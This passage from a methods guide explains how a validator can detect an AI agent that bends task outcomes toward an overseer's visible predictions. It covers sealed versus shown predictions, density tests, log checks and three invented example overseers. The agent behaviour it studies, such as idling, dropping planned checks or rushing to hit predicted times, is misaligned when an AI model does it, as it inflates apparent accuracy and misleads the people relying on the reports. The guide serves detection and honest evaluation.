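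Some choices require data, such as a realistic estimate of the agent's reach. The International Network's guide suggests using 70–80% of the test items to adjust the method and keeping the rest for the final result. That split would be wasteful for a density test, which needs many cases, and the guide says the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. A validator could choose the bin width from last month's log and save all of this month's for the test. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers also disclose how many versions they tried during development.

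In their study of p-hacking, Thomas and colleagues committed to their data sets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, and then tested six models that didn't exist on that date. A validator could similarly publish the validation plan before developers release the next version of the agent.

### 3. Log every run

The log should contain every run that starts, including those that crash or are restarted. Each entry needs the prediction, the time the overseer made it, the number the agent saw (if any) and the agent's version. The surrounding software should record task times in seconds. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that all their methods for estimating a prediction's effect require a record of the predictions. The International Network's guide recommends labelling each run with its purpose, such as debugging or final testing, which makes it harder to later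 dismiss an awkward result as a trial run.

Ordinary data cleaning can distort a density test, because deleting incomplete runs can create a jump in the density. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter out such runs before looking for cases where a model refused to do a task, and they say the right treatment depends on the goal of the analysis.

The validator should compare the share of runs missing from the sealed and shown groups. If 12% of a large number of shown runs are missing but only 5% of the sealed ones, showing the predictions is affecting which runs stay in the data.

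Slow outcomes can cause a similar problem. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that a validator may have to choose between waiting for all the outcomes and analysing those that have arrived. When the outcome is how long a task takes, results for short tasks arrive first, so an early analysis would over-represent them. It is better to include every task that started before a fixed date and wait until they have all ended.

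### 4. Run the density test

The validator now runs the planned density test on the tasks whose predictions were shown, counting exact matches separately. A jump in density is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that outcomes were bent to fit the predictions.

*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analysed 61,817 tasks by software developers, who estimated each task in minutes and timed their work with an electronic stopwatch. Tasks most often took exactly as long as estimated. Jones and Nichols point out that people may have hurried to finish on time or slowed down to use up the time available. Rounding may also have contributed, since there were smaller peaks at round numbers above and below the estimate. One way to investigate would be to look at tasks with unusual estimates, such as 12 minutes, which was surprisingly common in the project with the most tasks.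 Rounding is less likely to explain a peak in actual times at 12 minutes than one at 30 or 60.

If there is no jump, the validator should still carry out the remaining steps, because an agent that closes a fixed share of every gap doesn't create a jump.

### 5. Check the records

Next, the validator checks for errors that are too small, adjustments toward the prediction, and repairs that become necessary later. The validator should also read some of the records. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling cases that barely passed or failed, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps. For task times, the borderline cases would be runs that ended just before or just after the predicted time.

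AI reviewers can check thousands of records, which would be impractical for people to read. NIST uses them to look for cheating in agent evaluations, giving them a rubric of the known risks for each benchmark. A rubric for bending might include waiting without a reason, dropping a planned check and mentioning the predicted time. Keyword searches are less reliable, and Dubois and colleagues missed some refusals with one because models phrased them differently. The International Network's guide recommends checking AI reviewers against human judgements on a representative sample.

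The reviewers should also see runs with sealed predictions. If the agent drops planned checks just as often in those runs, dropped checks are not evidence that it is responding to the prediction.

### 6. Compare sealed with shown predictions

The validator should have randomly assigned tasks to the sealed and shown groups before any task started. The validator can now compare the two groups by the spread of their errors and by how many errors fall above and below zero. If the agent could have guessed the sealed predictions, the validator should also shift some of the shown predictions.

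The design of the experiment may affect the agent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) studies how people's responses to predictions depend on which cases come with a prediction, how often the model recommends action and how often it is right. An agent might similarly pay less attention to predictions if half its tasks don't come with one, and the experiment would then underestimate λ in ordinary work. Sealing only a tenth of the predictions would affect the agent less, but the validator would need about 2.8 times as many tasks in total to compare the two groups' errors with the same precision.

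### 7. Report skill from the sealed cases only

The validator reports the overseer's skill as its accuracy on the sealed predictions, with a margin of error. Accuracy on the shown predictions is a separate result that measures how closely outcomes match predictions when the agent can see them, which may be what a manager with a schedule wants to know. *Algometrics* (2026) similarly recommends that financial forecasters state whether they mean passive prediction or a forecast that people act on. In one of its simulations, the best passive forecaster was no longer the best once adoption passed about 0.44.

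A sealed score also needs a baseline. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents partway through a task how much more of a budget they would need, and compared the answers with a rule that assumed a constant rate of spending. For total cost in a simulated warehouse, the rule often did about as well as the agents. A validator could similarly compare an overseer's sealed predictions with the average time for each type of task.

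### Three invented overseers

The overseers and results below are invented. Each overseer predicts how many minutes each of 2,000 tasks will take, and the validator seals a random half of the predictions. As in earlier examples, the predictions have a variance of 64, and the unmanaged errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so a log of unmanaged outcomes would show an explained variance of 0.64.

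Overseer A's agent halves every gap it can see between the predicted and actual finish times. Overseer B's agent acts only when a task would finish up to two minutes late, and in half of those cases it manages to finish the task in the last minute before the predicted time instead.

Overseer C's agent ignores the predictions. However, C predicts in multiples of five minutes, and an old logging tool rounds the times of a quarter of the tasks to the nearest five minutes. The tool can therefore record a task that finishes two minutes late as finishing at exactly the predicted time, and the validator then counts it as on time.

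The table gives the expected results, without the chance variation that real logs would have. The Burgstahler–Dichev statistics are for the first minute after the predicted time and include Lahr's correction.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown tasks in the last minute before the predicted time and the first minute after | 131 and 131 | 131 and 33 | 130 and 50 |
| Sealed tasks in the same two minutes | 66 and 66 | 66 and 66 | 130 and 50 |
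| Burgstahler–Dichev statistic, shown | +0.5 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| Burgstahler–Dichev statistic, sealed | +0.1 | +0.1 | −4.1 |
| Standard deviation of errors, shown | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation of errors, sealed | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Variance explained, shown | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Variance explained, sealed | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Conclusion | The agent bends outcomes throughout, with λ about 0.5. Report 0.64, not 0.88. | The agent bends near misses. The 0.64 is sound, but the on-time rate is not. | The jump comes from rounding. The 0.64 is sound. |

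A validator who ran only the density test would pass A and suspect B and C. If the goal is to find inflated accuracy, those results are backwards, because only A's explained variance depends on the agent's help.

For A, λ is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. With 1,000 tasks in each group, its 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.53. The interval for the honest explained variance is about 0.60 to 0.68.

B's agent shifts the finish times of only about 65 of its 1,000 shown tasks, and none by very much, so the overall accuracy hardly changes. But 56.5% of the shown tasks finish within the predicted time, compared with 50% of the sealed ones. If B's developers advertise the share of tasks that finish on time, they should use the sealed figure.

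C's jump is the same size in both groups, so showing the prediction didn't cause it. But an agent that had guessed the sealed predictions could produce the same result. To check, the validator can leave out the tasks from the old logging tool. The jump should disappear if rounding caused it, but not if the agent is aiming for predictions it has guessed.

### When the validator can't seal predictions

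If the agent has to see every prediction, perhaps because a contract contains it, the validator may be able to shift each one by a small random amount. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that some systems already add random noise to their predictions to protect privacy. This noise can serve the same purpose if the log contains the number the agent saw.

The validator may also be able to randomise a decision that depends on the prediction. Suppose the agent never sees the prediction, but a manager assigns a second agent whenever the overseer predicts that a task will take more than an hour. If that is the only way the prediction affects how long the task takes, the validator can leave the predictions unchanged and randomly decide which tasks with predictions close to an hour get a second agent.

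A validator can also ask for the predictions after the tasks are finished. In their budget study, Lin and colleagues first recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed the record up to a certain point and asked for an estimate of what remained. They did this so that estimating wouldn't add to the resources the task used, but it also meant that the estimate couldn't influence the run. Similarly, a validator can give an overseer descriptions of old tasks and compare its predictions with the recorded times, provided its developers didn't train it on those times.

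Old records may have their own problems, because the agent may have changed since then or may have been working toward someone else's estimates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention that, similarly, doctors may have given aspirin to some of the patients in the original pre-eclampsia score's training data because they already suspected a high risk.

If none of these methods is available, the validator should report a range. Suppose the validator has only A's shown log, and tests on similar tasks suggest that the agent closes at most half of each gap. The explained variance without bending could then be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.88.

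### When there are few cases

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. These are worth working out before starting. If errors are normally distributed and each group has 20 tasks, a comparison of sealed and shown errors has an 80% chance of detecting bending only if λ is at least about 0.47, or about 0.33 with 50 tasks in each group. A density test is hardly worth running on so few tasks.

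A validator who needs to know only how skilled the overseer is can seal every prediction, which gives a more precise estimate than sealing half but doesn't show whether the agent bends its outcomes. Suppose there are 40 tasks and the sealed errors have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 4.9 to 7.7 minutes if all 40 predictions are sealed, but 4.6 to 8.8 if only half are. If the tasks are repeatable, running each one several times will also help.

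### When outcomes are yes or no

A test that the agent either passes or fails has no near misses to count, so the validator skips the density test. The regular-counts test can still detect an agent that keeps a running total. The validator mainly compares the pass rates of sealed and shown tests with the same predicted probability. A clear difference means the agent is responding to the prediction.

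These comparisons need many cases. With 50 tests in each group and pass rates near 50%, a difference must be about 28 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Effects on rare outcomes are even harder to detect. In the fashion website's data for men, only about 0.05% of recommendations led to a click, and the test detected the effect of position in 5% of samples of 1,000. When Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded most of the cases without a click, so that half the remaining cases had one, the detection rate rose to 23%. A validator can't choose the outcomes of future tests, but can favour tests that the agent passes about half the time when it hasn't seen a prediction.

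### When the prediction helps the agent plan

An agent may have good reason to use a prediction. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies and got better results with fewer resources. In the study by Lin and colleagues, stopping when the agent judged a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Always hiding useful information from an agent just to measure an overseer's skill would be wasteful.

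The validator can instead leave most predictions visible and permanently seal a small random share. Comparing the quality of the work in the two groups then shows whether visible predictions help. If tasks with visible predictions take less time and need no more repairs later, that is a good reason to keep showing the predictions, even though the agent is bending its outcomes in the sense used here. The validator can also retrain the overseer on the times from the sealed tasks, which its predictions haven't influenced.

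Shifting the prediction by a minute is better than giving the agent a standard budget of 30 minutes on every sealed task. Both give the agent something to plan around, but the shift also lets the validator measure the prediction's effect. Under a standard budget, an agent that closes half the gap between its usual time and its target would move all its times toward 30 minutes. The sealed tasks would no longer show how long the work takes without a target, and even a perfect overseer would seem to exaggerate the differences between tasks.

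With Overseer A, a manager can plan for errors of 3 minutes as long as the agent sees the predictions and keeps responding to them in the same way. If the manager gives the same kind of work to an agent that ignores the predictions, the manager needs to plan for errors of 6 minutes.
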